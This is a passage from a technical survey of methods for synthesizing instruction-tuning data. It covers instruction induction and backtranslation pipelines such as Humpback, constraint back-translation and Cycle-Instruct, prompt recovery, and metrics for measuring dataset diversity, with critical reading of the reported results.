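All six scores rose slightly. The 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama solved six more of HumanEval's 164 problems. On 1,000 data-science problems, its score fell from 40.2% to 39.9%, while the other two models improved by one and two points.

The evidence for the selection step is weaker than it first appears. Choosing one of the ten instructions at random gave 72.6% on HumanEval, no better than the original data alone. But in a separate test, generating only one instruction per program gave 75.6%. These procedures are almost the same, so much of the three-point difference may be noise. Keeping the best three or five instructions per program lowered the score to 70.1%, which suggests many of the lower-ranked ones were wrong.

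The order of training mattered more. Training on the GPT-4 data first and the new pairs last gave 64.0%, well below the result without any new pairs. Inferred instructions seem to work here as preparation for better data. A second round of the procedure brought no significant improvement.

Running the code gives a firmer check than asking the model. *Semi-Instruct* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had a model read a human-written program and produce an instruction, test inputs and a tidier version of the code. It ran the inputs through the original program to get the correct outputs, then kept the tidier version only if it produced the same outputs. Of 126,000 programs, 54,000 passed, and 40,000 remained after similar instructions were removed. This method compares the new code with the original directly but checks the instruction only indirectly. If the instruction misdescribes the program,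 test inputs based on it may crash the original program, but they may also run without error.

### Labelled classification data

Classification datasets are well suited to inferring instructions because they already have reliable outputs, but a label such as "1" or "literal" gives little information about the task. Møller and Aiello (2024), in *Prompt Refinement or Fine-tuning?*, gave GPT-3.5 a text, the list of possible labels and the correct label, and asked for an instruction that the label could be a response to. They repeated this for up to 4,000 texts in each of 44 datasets, then removed instructions that repeated the text, revealed the label or had the wrong format.

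Averaged over 23 tasks, Llama 2 reached 47.9% accuracy after training with the inferred instructions, compared with 35.4% after training with one fixed human instruction per task. Llama 3, the stronger model, did slightly better with the fixed instructions, at 75.0% against 73.9%. Møller and Aiello tested the models trained on inferred instructions with instructions from that same training set, so the experiment doesn't show how either model would handle unfamiliar wording.

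Inferring one instruction for a whole dataset is cheaper. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *DYNOSAUR*, gave GPT-3.5 a dataset's name, its column names, a few rows and sometimes its description. The model wrote instructions and chose the input and output columns for each. For a collection of e-books, for instance, it wrote a task to predict the year of publication from the title and author. This method produced 5,740 valid, distinct tasks and about 800,000 examples for $11.50. The cost was low because each instruction could be reused with up to 200 rows.

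A few rows of a dataset may not include every label, so GPT-3.5 could not always infer the allowed answers from them. Yin and colleagues had a program count the distinct outputs in the full dataset. If there were fewer than ten, it added the complete list to the instruction.

A 3-billion-parameter T5 model trained on 67,000 of these examples scored 40.4 on Super-NaturalInstructions, compared with 36.6 for one trained on Alpaca's data. The benefit did not extend to everyday requests. When Yin and colleagues added their data to Alpaca's for a LLaMA model, raters found the answers more helpful in 18.7% of cases and less helpful in 22.2%, with no difference in the rest. Labelled datasets mostly contain traditional language-processing tasks, even when they are given new instructions.

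### Recovering the exact prompt

Prompt recovery is stricter than instruction induction, since it tries to reconstruct the actual words that someone gave a model. It can help investigate, for example, whether a service's hidden prompt can leak. It is also much harder, because many prompts lead to nearly the same response.

In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read a response in reverse and predict the prompt one token at a time, from last to first. They trained it on reversed text generated by the target model, Qwen3-0.6B, and then on 400 real prompts with the target model's responses. They compared their model with Output-to-Prompt, an earlier method that adapts a pretrained model.

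| Method and source of the responses | Exact score | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Backward model, Qwen3-0.6B | 64.8 | 86.1 |
| Output-to-Prompt, Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 89.4 |
| Backward model, Llama 2 7B | 17 | 84 |

The 64.8% score that Suhail and colleagues describe as exact match probably counts matching tokens rather than whole prompts. Their average score for overlapping tokens is slightly lower, which could not happen if 64.8% of the prompts were completely correct. Recovering more of the words also did not mean recovering more of the meaning, since Output-to-Prompt got far fewer words right but produced prompts slightly closer in meaning to the originals.

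An instruction inferred for training data has to be plausible, but it doesn't have to match the original prompt. The loss depends on the instruction in the dataset, so a pair is sound if the response answers that instruction well. The original prompt may even be a worse choice, since it could be vague or refer to an earlier conversation. A text written by a person may never have had a prompt, which is the case covered in the next section. The response does have to answer the inferred instruction fully, and a round-trip check can test this by generating a new response to that instruction.

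### Prompts for one pair and for several

With a single pair, the prompt has to prevent both the general and the specific fault:

> Below are an input, the permitted labels and the correct label. Write an instruction that someone could have given to get this label. It must also work for other inputs of the same kind. Explain how to choose between the labels and list all of them. Do not quote the input or hint at which label is correct here.
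>
> Input: The screen cracked after two days, and nobody answers my emails.
> Permitted labels: DEFECT, DELIVERY, SERVICE
> Correct label: DEFECT

A good inferred instruction would be "Decide which problem bothers the customer most. Answer DEFECT for a faulty product, DELIVERY for a late or missing one, or SERVICE for poor treatment by staff." "Classify this message" would be too general, and "Say that the product is faulty" would state the answer.

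Two other instructions fit this pair just as well. One is to label the first problem that the customer mentions, and the other is to answer DEFECT whenever there is any fault in the product. With several pairs, the prompt can ask the model to compare such alternatives:

> The same instruction produced all the labels below. Write three different instructions that would explain the first pair. Test each one on the other pairs and discard any that gives a wrong label. Then write out the simplest one that remains, with all the permitted labels. If none remains, write NONE.
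>
> Permitted labels: DEFECT, DELIVERY, SERVICE
>
> 1. The screen cracked after two days, and nobody answers my emails. → DEFECT
> 2. One glass had a tiny chip, but I am writing because your staff were so rude. → SERVICE
> 3. The lamp works well, though it took three weeks to arrive. → DELIVERY

The chipped glass rules out both alternatives, since each would give DEFECT, but the lamp rules out neither. An extra pair reduces the number of instructions that fit only if at least one of them would give a different output from the one in the pair. Having extra pairs also allows some to be held back to measure execution accuracy, which isn't possible with a single pair.

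In *Prompt-MII*, Xiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how much extra input-output pairs help. They used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to write instructions from labelled examples. They rewarded the model when a fixed copy of it, given the instruction, classified other examples correctly. They trained on 3,430 datasets and tested on 90 others. The scores are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages over the labels.

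| Number of pairs | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction from the untrained model | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.3 | 35.4 | 33.6 |
| Instruction from the trained model | 38.8 | 41.5 | 43.3 | 41.6 | 40.5 |
| The pairs themselves, no inferred instruction | 34.7 | 38.5 | 40.6 | 42.4 | 43.0 |

A bare list of labels scored 25.3, so even five pairs helped considerably. The trained model did best with 20 pairs and then got worse, while showing the pairs directly kept improving the score as more were added. One likely reason is that training used prompts of at most 4,000 tokens, and 50 pairs usually exceed that. Chen and colleagues found that adding example questions usually stopped helping after three. Three questions beat one in 19 of 20 model configurations, but five beat three in only seven, perhaps because each question came with a long strategy.

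Neither study chose its examples to separate competing instructions. In a random sample of complaints, most would probably resemble the one about the lamp, and adding more of them would lengthen the prompt without ruling out any of those instructions.

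## Writing an instruction for a text that already exists

Instruction backtranslation keeps a human-written text as the response and generates only the instruction. The idea comes from machine translation. A system that translates German into English learns from pairs of matching sentences, but most English text has no German version. Back-translation uses an inverse model to translate English text into German, then adds the resulting pairs to the training data. The machine translation paper *Cued@wmt19* (2019) calls the technique well established but notes that the amount of synthetic data must be balanced against the real pairs.

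In these pairs, the system always learns to write the human sentence. The machine-made German may be awkward, but it is used only as input. In the same way, a student model trained on backtranslated instructions takes a generated instruction as input and learns to write human text.

The comparison with translation is limited because an instruction contains much less than its response. An English sentence largely determines its German translation because the two have the same content, but many instructions could fit the same text. Many web pages would also not be a good answer to any request, whereas any English sentence can be translated into German. Li and colleagues, who introduced instruction backtranslation, therefore assume that some web texts are excellent answers to requests a user might make, and that a model can guess those requests.

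### Prompting a model or training a backward model

The simplest way to get an instruction for a text is to ask an existing model to write one. In *LongForm*, Köksal, Schick and colleagues (2023) did this for 15,000 texts, 5,000 from the openings of Wikipedia articles and 10,000 from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They grouped the web pages by content into 10,000 clusters and took one page from each, so that a few popular subjects wouldn't dominate.

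The prompt presented the text as an output, left the instruction blank, and included the question of what kind of instruction the text could answer. Half of the examples used this formal version. For another 30%, the prompt presented the text as a chatbot's reply to an informal message, and for the remaining 20%, as the best search result for a query. For some examples, a program then added a request for a certain length, calculated from the text.

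Li and colleagues instead trained a backward model, which reads a response and predicts the instruction. For a seed set *S* of instructions *I* and responses *R*, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{back}} = -\sum_{(I,R)\in S}\log P(I\mid R) = -\sum_{(I,R)\in S}\;\sum_{j=1}^{|I|}\log P\left(i_j\mid R, i_1,\dots,i_{j-1}\right)$$

where *i*ⱼ is the *j*-th token of the instruction. This is the ordinary instruction-tuning loss with the roles swapped, so only the tokens of the instruction count. After training, the model reads a text that has no instruction and writes a likely one.

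A backward model can start from a base model and a few thousand pairs, without help from a stronger model. That was an advantage in 2023, when Köksal and colleagues had to use OpenAI's text-davinci-003. But a backward model also imitates the style of its seed set. For example, *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) suggests that the length of the seed instructions influences the length of the generated ones. Prompting needs no seed set, and changing the style only takes a new prompt. Now that capable open models are easy to get, prompting is probably the better choice for most projects. The prompts have changed little. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) uses a prompt that has a model read a response carefully and infer the instruction that produced it, although the goal there is to judge responses.

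Köksal and colleagues tested their data by tuning a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to write recipes, stories and long answers to questions. They scored the results with METEOR, which measures word overlap with a human-written reference. The model scored 13.6 when tuned on existing language-processing tasks alone. Adding the 15,000 backtranslated examples raised the score to 19.9, while adding real questions and answers from Stack Exchange and WikiHow instead raised it to 18.6. The backtranslated set was more than twice as large as the set of real questions, which may explain the small difference. Still, guessed instructions were at least roughly as useful as real ones for this purpose.

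### Whether the guessed instruction fits

Paid annotators judged 97 of 100 *LongForm* instructions relevant to the paired texts. This supports the assumption that a model can guess a suitable request, but relevance is a low standard. Köksal and colleagues found that detailed texts such as news articles sometimes contain much more than the instruction asks for. A student model trained on such pairs may give a long response to a simple question.

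One of Li and colleagues' examples has a subtler mismatch. The text is a page from a sports coaching business, describing its programs of 8 or 12 sessions and the reports it writes for parents. In the generated instruction, the owner of the business asks what to include in materials for parents. The page could serve as those materials, but it isn't advice on what to include in them. An annotator who checked only for relevance would probably accept the pair.

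Some generated questions also depend on a document the student will never see. Patel and colleagues, who start from templates taken from real queries, found this problem in the methods they compared with their own. Their example is "What club does Helen like?", which makes no sense without the text about Helen.

A guessed instruction is harder to check for human text than for model output. In the prompt recovery described in the previous section, Suhail and colleagues can give the reconstructed prompt to the model that wrote the response and see whether it produces the same text again. No model wrote a human's web page, so *HSS-Synth* (2026), a method for the humanities and social sciences, uses a different check. A model first lists concrete requirements that would lead to the document, then writes an instruction together with a persona for variety. In a round-trip check, the pipeline then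 generates a new answer to the instruction and discards the pair if that answer is not consistent with the original document.

### Humpback

Li and colleagues called their model Humpback. They built it in 2023 from Meta's LLaMA models in the following steps:

1. They took 3,200 English pairs from OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations. They used only opening exchanges, and only responses that annotators had ranked highest.
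2. They extracted passages from web pages in the ClueWeb corpus. Each passage was the text under one heading and had 600 to 3,000 characters. Filters removed repetitive text and headings such as "advertisement".
3. A backward model trained on the 3,200 seed pairs wrote an instruction for each passage, which gave 502,133 candidate pairs.
4. A forward model, trained on the same seed pairs in the usual direction, rated every candidate from 1 to 5.
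5. The researchers trained a better forward model on the seed pairs and the top-rated candidates. This model rated all the candidates again.
6. They trained the final model on the seed pairs and the 41,821 candidates that scored at least 4.5 in the second round, about 8% of the total.

The rating prompt defines a 5 as a perfect answer from an AI assistant, with no irrelevant sentences. A helpful, complete answer that reads like a blog post gets only a 3. The self-rating therefore selects for an assistant's tone as well as quality, and rejects good answers written in an ordinary human voice.

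Li and colleagues also marked the source of each training example, a method borrowed from machine translation. They added the sentence "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant." to seed examples and "Answer with knowledge from web search." to web examples, and included both sentences when using the model. The model had a win rate of 66.5% against text-davinci-003, compared with 60.0% for a model trained and used without these sentences. Each figure has a standard error of about three points, so the benefit is uncertain.

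The selection step made a much clearer difference. Adding unselected candidates did not improve the 7-billion-parameter model, however many Li and colleagues added. When they added only top-rated candidates, the model kept improving as the number grew. The top-rated candidates alone were no better than the seed data alone, but the two together were much better than either. Li and colleagues think the model learns the style of an assistant from the seed data, while the web data adds variety.

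The selection worked even though the ratings were poor. One of the researchers labelled 250 candidates by hand and judged 20% of them to be good. The table compares the models' selections with those labels.

| Rating model | Share of selected pairs that were good | Share of good pairs it found |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 44% | 9% |
| Second round | 52% | 44% |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 88% | 92% |

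If the second-round figure held for the whole dataset, about 20,000 of the 41,821 pairs were poor. Raising the share of good pairs from a fifth to a half was apparently enough to help, and a better filter might have helped more. Models trained on just 100 selected pairs had win rates of 35.7%, 37.7% and 41.0% for the three raters, in table order, although these differences are also close to the margin of error.

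The main test was AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of text-davinci-003. These are the win rates from August 2023:

| Model | Human-annotated examples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback 33B | 3,000 | 79.84% |
| Guanaco 33B | 9,000 | 65.96% |
| Humpback 65B | 3,000 | 83.71% |
| Guanaco 65B | 9,000 | 71.80% |
| LIMA 65B | 1,000 | 62.70% |
| Humpback 70B | 3,000 | 87.94% |
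| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 1.4 million | 92.66% |

Guanaco is the closest comparison, because its training data comes from the same collection as Humpback's seed pairs. Humpback scored 12 to 14 points higher with a third as many annotated examples. The 70-billion-parameter version of Humpback uses Llama 2, a stronger base model, but did not match Meta's chat model, which was trained on far more human data.

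A higher win rate does not always mean more correct answers. Li and colleagues present Humpback's answer to a question about a jogger's average speed as an improvement over the answer from the model trained on seed data alone, but both answers are wrong. The jogger covers 6 miles in 45 minutes, which is 8 miles per hour. The seed model's answer is 4 miles per hour, and Humpback's is 13.33.

### Whether web texts are good answers

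Only a small share of web text seems to be usable. Humpback kept 8% of its candidates. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* used a different web corpus, Dolma, and a similar self-rating, in which 13.6% of the pairs scored 5. These percentages are only a rough guide because such ratings are unreliable.

In *REInstruct*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2024) chose texts with fixed rules instead of ratings. They kept texts of 1,200 to 3,000 characters in which four to ten paragraphs begin with a command ("Dress moderately") or an "-ing" form, and almost none begin another way. They removed texts with more than two words such as "I" or "we", more than one question mark, or signs of advertising such as "®". Most of the remaining texts gave practical advice. A backward model trained on about 3,000 OpenAssistant pairs then wrote an instruction for each.

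They then tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the seed pairs and 8,000 new ones, and compared several versions on AlpacaEval.

| Data added to the seed pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 61.70% |
| Selected texts, rewritten as assistant answers | 63.78% |
| Random texts, rewritten the same way | 61.42% |
| Selected texts, unchanged | 49.19% |

With 805 prompts, each score has a standard error of nearly two points. The gain in the second row could therefore be due to chance, although it grew to 3.7 points with 32,000 texts. The loss in the last row is far too large to be due to chance. Even texts that the rules picked as helpful advice made the model worse when Chen and colleagues used them unchanged.

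Their examples suggest why. One text gives sound advice on preparing for cosmetic surgery, then ends with a link to a post about dentists in Phoenix. Another explains how to polish scratched windows, then recommends a repair company. A student model trained on the unchanged texts learns to produce these endings. Rewriting can remove them, but the model that did the rewriting had learned from 4,000 examples written by ChatGPT, so part of the gain may come from ChatGPT rather than from the web texts.

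Chen and colleagues also tried to reproduce Humpback's self-rating on 32,000 of their selected texts. In the first round, the model rated about half of the pairs 5 and the other half 4. In the second, it rated nearly all of them 5, so the filter removed almost nothing. They suggest that a 7-billion-parameter model may be too weak to rate the pairs well, since Li and colleagues may have used a larger one, and that ClueWeb contains better text than C4. Their rules had also removed the worst texts beforehand, which left fewer bad ones to filter out. The experiment shows that self-rating can fail, but it isn't a full replication of the original.

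The results from *LongForm* are more favorable to unchanged web text, probably because Köksal and colleagues measured success with METEOR, which gives higher scores to text that resembles human writing. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 chooses the better answer, and it is likely to mark down a chatty blog post. One example in *LongForm* pairs "Describe your favorite snack food" with a post whose author loves pizza rolls and expects to die of them before 30. The post is a good response for a student model learning to imitate people, but it would be strange coming from an assistant.

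Recent pipelines often use the human text as a source rather than as the response. *Mimir* turns book reviews into summarization tasks, encyclopedia articles into questions and answers, and pairs of related documents into tasks that transform one into the other, instead of training on the documents directly. The answers can still be checked against a human-written source, and the document no longer has to be a good answer itself.

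### Adding requirements that the response already meets

Constraint back-translation starts from a complete pair and works out additional requirements from the response. Suppose the instruction is "Why do leaves turn yellow in autumn?" and the response is:

> Leaves look green because of chlorophyll. In autumn, trees stop making it. Yellow pigments that were there all along then show through.

The response has three sentences and 22 words, and it names chlorophyll. The instruction can therefore become "Why do leaves turn yellow in autumn? Answer in exactly three sentences and at most 30 words, and mention chlorophyll." In the notation used for paraphrases, adding a list of requirements *c* makes the set of correct responses smaller while keeping the old response *R* in it:

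$$R \in C(I + c, x) \subseteq C(I, x)$$

The more common method is to add requirements first and then have a strong model write a new response. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models*, argue against this because even strong models often miss some of the requirements and the quality of the writing suffers. When they had Llama 3 70B answer 100 instructions with and without constraints, GPT-4o gave the constrained answers top marks for coherence, fluency and other qualities less often.

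Qi and colleagues took 4,500 pairs with responses of more than 300 words from existing datasets. Llama 3 70B listed requirements that each response met, such as its tone or the number of paragraphs, and then checked its own list. Scripts, rather than the model, wrote six kinds of requirement that a program can measure, including length, keywords and punctuation. The final instructions usually combine six to eight requirements. The resulting dataset, Crab, has 13,500 examples with an average of 7.1 requirements each.

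A Mistral 7B model trained with Crab averaged 48.9 on IFEval and FollowBench, two benchmarks of complicated instructions. The same model scored 46.2 when trained on data from instruction backtranslation, where a model had to infer both the task and the requirements from the response. Part of Crab's advantage came from also training the Mistral model to predict the requirements from the instruction and response. Without this extra objective, it scored 47.3.

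The method can only find requirements that some existing response meets. If no response in the dataset imitates Shakespeare, no new instruction will require it. This is probably why Qi and colleagues' model did much worse on style requirements than a model trained on data made in the usual order.

Errors can also get past the checks. Qi and colleagues found very few when they reviewed 50 examples, but the example printed in their paper has at least two. The response explains a sequence of moves for solving a Rubik's Cube. Every word is required to have at least 15 characters, but almost none do. The revised instruction also limits the sequence to ten moves, but the response gives 13 and states that there are ten. A student model trained on this pair would learn to ignore a limit and claim to have met it.

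### Cycle-Instruct

Humpback, *REInstruct* and Crab all need some existing pairs. In *CYCLE-INSTRUCT*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to do without them by training a forward and a backward model on each other's output.

1. A program splits the text into paragraphs. Any paragraph with a question mark counts as a question, and every other paragraph counts as an answer.
2. A model rewrites each question paragraph as one clear question and tidies each answer paragraph without adding information.
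3. The forward model writes an answer to every real question.
4. The backward model learns to reconstruct the real questions from those generated answers.
5. The backward model then writes a question for every real answer.
6. The forward model learns to reconstruct the real answers from those generated questions.

Steps 3 to 6 can repeat, though the main experiments used one round. If a hat marks generated text, the two losses are

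$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{back}} = -\frac{1}{N_Q}\sum_{i=1}^{N_Q}\log P(I_i\mid \hat{R}_i), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{forward}} = -\frac{1}{N_A}\sum_{j=1}^{N_A}\log P(R_j\mid \hat{I}_j)$$

where *N*_Q and *N*_A are the numbers of questions and answers. As in machine translation, each model reads generated text and learns to produce real text. The final dataset does not keep to this principle, however. It combines the real answers and their generated questions with the real questions and their generated answers, so some of the responses the student learns from are the forward model's own.

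An optional last step removes the worst pairs. For each pair, the opposite model uses the generated half to reconstruct the real half. If the generated half is an instruction, for example, the forward model answers it, and a program measures the distance in meaning between this answer and the real one. The program groups the real texts into 200 clusters by content and, in each cluster, drops the 5% of pairs with the largest distances. Filtering within clusters keeps the program from deleting a whole subject just because its texts are hard to reconstruct.

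Shen and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3.1 8B. The scores below are average accuracy on four benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and reading. Without tuning, the model scored 47.13.

| Source of the text | Best backtranslation from seeds | Cycle-Instruct | With pruning | Full supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 50.84 | 53.24 | 54.17 | 54.99 |
| Dolly | 48.03 | 51.07 | 51.00 | 53.45 |
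| OpenAssistant conversations | 50.75 | 51.72 | 51.98 | 51.69 |
| WikiHow articles | 49.63 | 50.62 | 51.07 | 50.97 |

On Alpaca-GPT4, the model trained on pruned data scored within a point of one trained on the complete original pairs. However, most of its improvement over the untuned model came from a single benchmark of counterfactual questions, where accuracy rose from 59.5% to 77.4%. Pruning helped by about a point on Alpaca-GPT4 and made little difference on the other datasets.

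The seed-based methods in the table are also weaker than Humpback. They used 5% to 20% of the original pairs as seeds, and Shen and colleagues don't describe a step for selecting the better results. Since Humpback gained nothing from its web data until it added such a step, the comparison doesn't show that Cycle-Instruct would beat a complete backtranslation pipeline.

Most of the tests also avoided the difficulties of raw text. Three of the five datasets (Alpaca-GPT4, Dolly and a set of medical questions) consist of curated pairs of instructions and answers. Shen and colleagues hid the answer in half of the pairs and the instruction in the other half. For Alpaca-GPT4, this left 10,000 clear instructions and 10,000 responses that GPT-4 had written to instructions. The assumption that the texts are good answers was therefore already true.

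Dolly was harder because its instructions covered many different tasks, such as classifying a list of items. The backward model tended to write generic questions that left out the details of the task. Further rounds made the questions more specific and narrowed the gap.

The OpenAssistant and WikiHow tests are closer to raw text, and on them Cycle-Instruct slightly outperformed full supervision. But GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model, wrote the missing halves for the fully supervised version, so the comparison was with another synthetic dataset rather than human annotation. WikiHow is also unusually suitable, since nearly every article explains how to do something. The question-mark rule would probably cause more problems on ordinary web pages. It treats a paragraph of advice that opens with "Tired of scratched windows?" as a question, and it finds no questions in a story or report that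 contains none.

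## Measuring how varied a set of instructions is

A set of instructions can vary in wording, topic, task type, difficulty and the kind of response it asks for. A set that is varied in one of these ways may be uniform in another:

| Set A | Set B |
|---|---|
| Summarize this article about coral reefs in one sentence | Write one sentence about the number 7 |
| In a single sentence, what does this report on interest rates say? | Write a program that prints the multiples of 7 |
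| Boil this interview with a goalkeeper down to one sentence | Write a proof that the square root of 7 is irrational |

Set A has three topics and three very different wordings, but every instruction asks for a one-sentence summary. Set B has one topic and one sentence pattern, but its instructions ask for a sentence, a program and a proof, and the proof is much harder to write than the sentence. A thousand instructions like those in set A would teach a student model little except how to summarize.

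Wang and colleagues estimated the variety of tasks in Self-Instruct by extracting each instruction's main verb and its object. The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, accounted for only 14% of the instructions, which suggests a wide range. But about half of the instructions had no such verb and object, often because they were questions. The method would also count "summarize article" and "boil interview" in set A as two different tasks. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes another approach, which is to have a language model write detailed tags for each instruction and then count the tags.

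### ROUGE-L and the 0.7 rule

Self-Instruct's filter for similar wording uses ROUGE-L, the same word-overlap score that served as its benchmark metric. Lin, in *ROUGE*, designed it for grading summaries. For two texts *X* and *Y* with *m* and *n* words, and equal weight on precision and recall,

$$\text{ROUGE-L}(X, Y) = \frac{2\,\text{LCS}(X, Y)}{m + n}$$

where LCS is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. Self-Instruct adds a new instruction to the pool only if it scores below 0.7 against every instruction already there. Suppose the pool contains "Write a poem about the sea":

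| New instruction | Shared words | ROUGE-L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a poem about the moon | 5 | 10/12 = 0.83 | Rejected |
| Compose verses on the ocean | 1 | 2/11 = 0.18 | Kept |

The rule keeps the instruction that repeats the task and rejects the one with a new topic. It still helps when a model writes "Write a poem about the ..." hundreds of times, which Self-Instruct had to prevent.

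Word order and length also affect the score. "Using only the text below, list three causes of the war" scores 0.55 against the same instruction with its two halves swapped. Two three-word instructions that differ in one word score 0.67, so the filter keeps both. Two ten-word instructions that differ in three words score 0.70, so it rejects the second. In the opening example, the average pairwise score is 0.23 in set A and 0.44 in set B, so by this measure the three summaries are the more varied set.

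### MinHash

Comparing every pair among Self-Instruct's 52,445 instructions takes about 1.4 billion comparisons, and current datasets can be a hundred times larger. MinHash is a quick way to find near-duplicates in wording. It treats a text as the set of its short word sequences, and estimates the Jaccard similarity of two such sets *A* and *B*:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

With three-word sequences, the sea and moon instructions have four sequences each and share three, so *J* = 3/5.

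A hash function gives every sequence a number that is effectively random, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each text. Every sequence in the two texts combined is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two texts therefore have the same minimum with probability *J*:

$$P\big(\min h(A) = \min h(B)\big) = J(A, B)$$

Repeating this with 100 hash functions gives each text a signature of 100 numbers. The share of numbers that match between two texts' signatures estimates *J* with a standard error of at most 0.05. The program can then group texts whose signatures partly match and compare texts only within each group.

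Like ROUGE-L, MinHash does not account for meaning. "Compose verses on the ocean" shares no three-word sequence with the sea instruction, so *J* = 0. Conversely, if a dataset puts the same long preamble before every instruction, unrelated tasks look almost identical.

### Distance between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The usual distance between two texts *x* and *y* with embeddings *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*) is

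$$d(x, y) = 1 - \cos\big(f(x), f(y)\big)$$

This can show that the sea and ocean instructions are close. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) uses it in a filter similar to Self-Instruct's. The filter accepts a new example only if its cosine similarity to every selected example is below a threshold *τ*.

No single value of *τ* works universally, because the distances depend on the model that computes the embeddings. In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the average distance between random examples from one pool was 0.63 with Llama 3 8B and 0.23 with Qwen2.5 7B. Embeddings can also put two mathematics problems close together because they look alike, even if they need different solutions.

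Researchers score a whole set by averaging the distances between all pairs of examples, or the distance from each example to its nearest neighbor. They often report several such figures. *LongCrafter* (2026), for example, presents a dataset of long-document tasks that scores best on six metrics. One counts distinct three-word sequences, and the other five measure how spread out the embeddings are, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent measures would be.

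### Facility location and QDIT

The facility location function measures how well a selected set *A* covers a larger pool *V*:

$$d(A) = \sum_{v \in V} \max_{a \in A} \text{sim}(a, v)$$

The score is the sum, over every example in the pool, of its similarity to the closest selected example. Suppose a pool has 90 requests for poems and 10 for code. Each request has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.9 to others in its group, and 0.2 to those in the other group. If the selected set contains one poem request, adding a second raises the score by only 0.1, while adding a coding request raises it by 7.1.

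The score depends on the pool. If the pool contains only poem requests, a set containing just one of them scores high. Rare tasks add little to the score, and adding near-duplicates never lowers it.

Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, combined this function with a quality score *q* in a method called QDIT. At each step, QDIT adds the example *a* with the highest value of

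$$(1-\alpha)\,\big[d(A \cup \{a\}) - d(A)\big] + \alpha\, q(a)$$

They selected 1,000 to 10,000 examples from each of five datasets and tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on them. Compared with selection by quality alone, QDIT improved the average score in head-to-head comparisons by 4.2%. Much of that came from Alpaca, where the gain was 11.5%, while the gain on UltraChat, a set of 1.3 million conversations, was 0.2%. The benefit was more consistent on the prompts each model handled worst. A reward model, trained to predict human preferences, rated the worst tenth of answers higher with QDIT than with quality-only selection on all five datasets, by 5.2% on average.

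Too much weight on variety hurt performance, which dropped significantly at *α* = 0.1. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that QDIT works partly by including training instructions similar to those in the test. For one test prompt, a request for help with a short video, QDIT's selection contained a request for a short video about nutrition, while the closest instruction in the quality-only selection was unrelated.

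### The log-determinant measure

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets*, start from a table of similarities between all *N* examples. The entry for examples *i* and *j*, represented by vectors *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ, is

$$L_{ij} = \exp\left(-\gamma\,\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2\right)$$

The determinant of this matrix is large when the examples are unlike each other. For two examples with similarity *s* it equals 1 − *s*², which is 0.99 for *s* = 0.1, 0.19 for *s* = 0.9 and zero for identical examples. The log-determinant distance compares the dataset with an ideal one of the same size, made of random points on a sphere, whose similarity matrix is *R*:

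$$\text{LDD} = \frac{1}{N}\log\frac{\det R}{\det L}$$

A lower LDD means more variety. Across nine instruction datasets, LDD had a correlation of −0.85 with the performance of a LLaMA model tuned on each. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.97 to −0.43, because there were only nine datasets.

LDD predicted performance only when the vectors were gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the model's parameters, and not when they were ordinary embeddings. It also becomes infinite if the dataset contains even one exact duplicate, because the determinant is then zero.

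### NovelSum

Yang and colleagues tested 11 existing measures and then designed their own. They combined three collections of conversations into a pool of about 396,000 examples and built 53 datasets of 10,000 examples each. Some were random samples, some came from selection methods that favor variety, and others repeated a few examples many times. The researchers tuned Llama 3 8B on each dataset and combined its scores on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, another chat test that GPT-4 grades. They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 7B on 25 datasets.

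Their measure, NovelSum, adds up the novelty *v* of every example in the dataset *D*:

$$\text{NovelSum}(D) = \sum_{x_i \in D} v(x_i), \qquad v(x_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \left(\frac{1}{\text{rank}_i(j)}\right)^{\alpha} \sigma(x_j)^{\beta}\, d(x_i, x_j)$$

Here rankᵢ(*j*) is 1 for the nearest neighbor of example *i*, 2 for the next nearest and so on. With *α* = 1, the setting Yang and colleagues use, the distance to the tenth neighbor counts a tenth as much as the distance to the first. The factor *σ* is larger where the pool is crowded:

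$$\sigma(x_j) = \frac{1}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} d\big(x_j, N_k(x_j)\big)}$$

where *N*ₖ(*x*ⱼ) is the *k*-th nearest neighbor in the whole pool and *K* = 10. A small difference between two mathematics problems therefore counts for more than the same difference in a sparse region. The exponent *β* = 0.5 moderates this effect.

The datasets with repeated examples show how the measures differ. Each column below is a dataset of 10,000 training examples.

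| Measure | All different | 5,000 examples, twice each | 100 examples, 100 times each | One example, 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 0.870 | 0.871 | 0.866 | 0.887 |
| Average cosine distance | 0.634 | 0.634 | 0.634 | 0 |
| Nearest-neighbor distance | 0.606 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Facility location, in 100,000s | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.52 | 1.25 |
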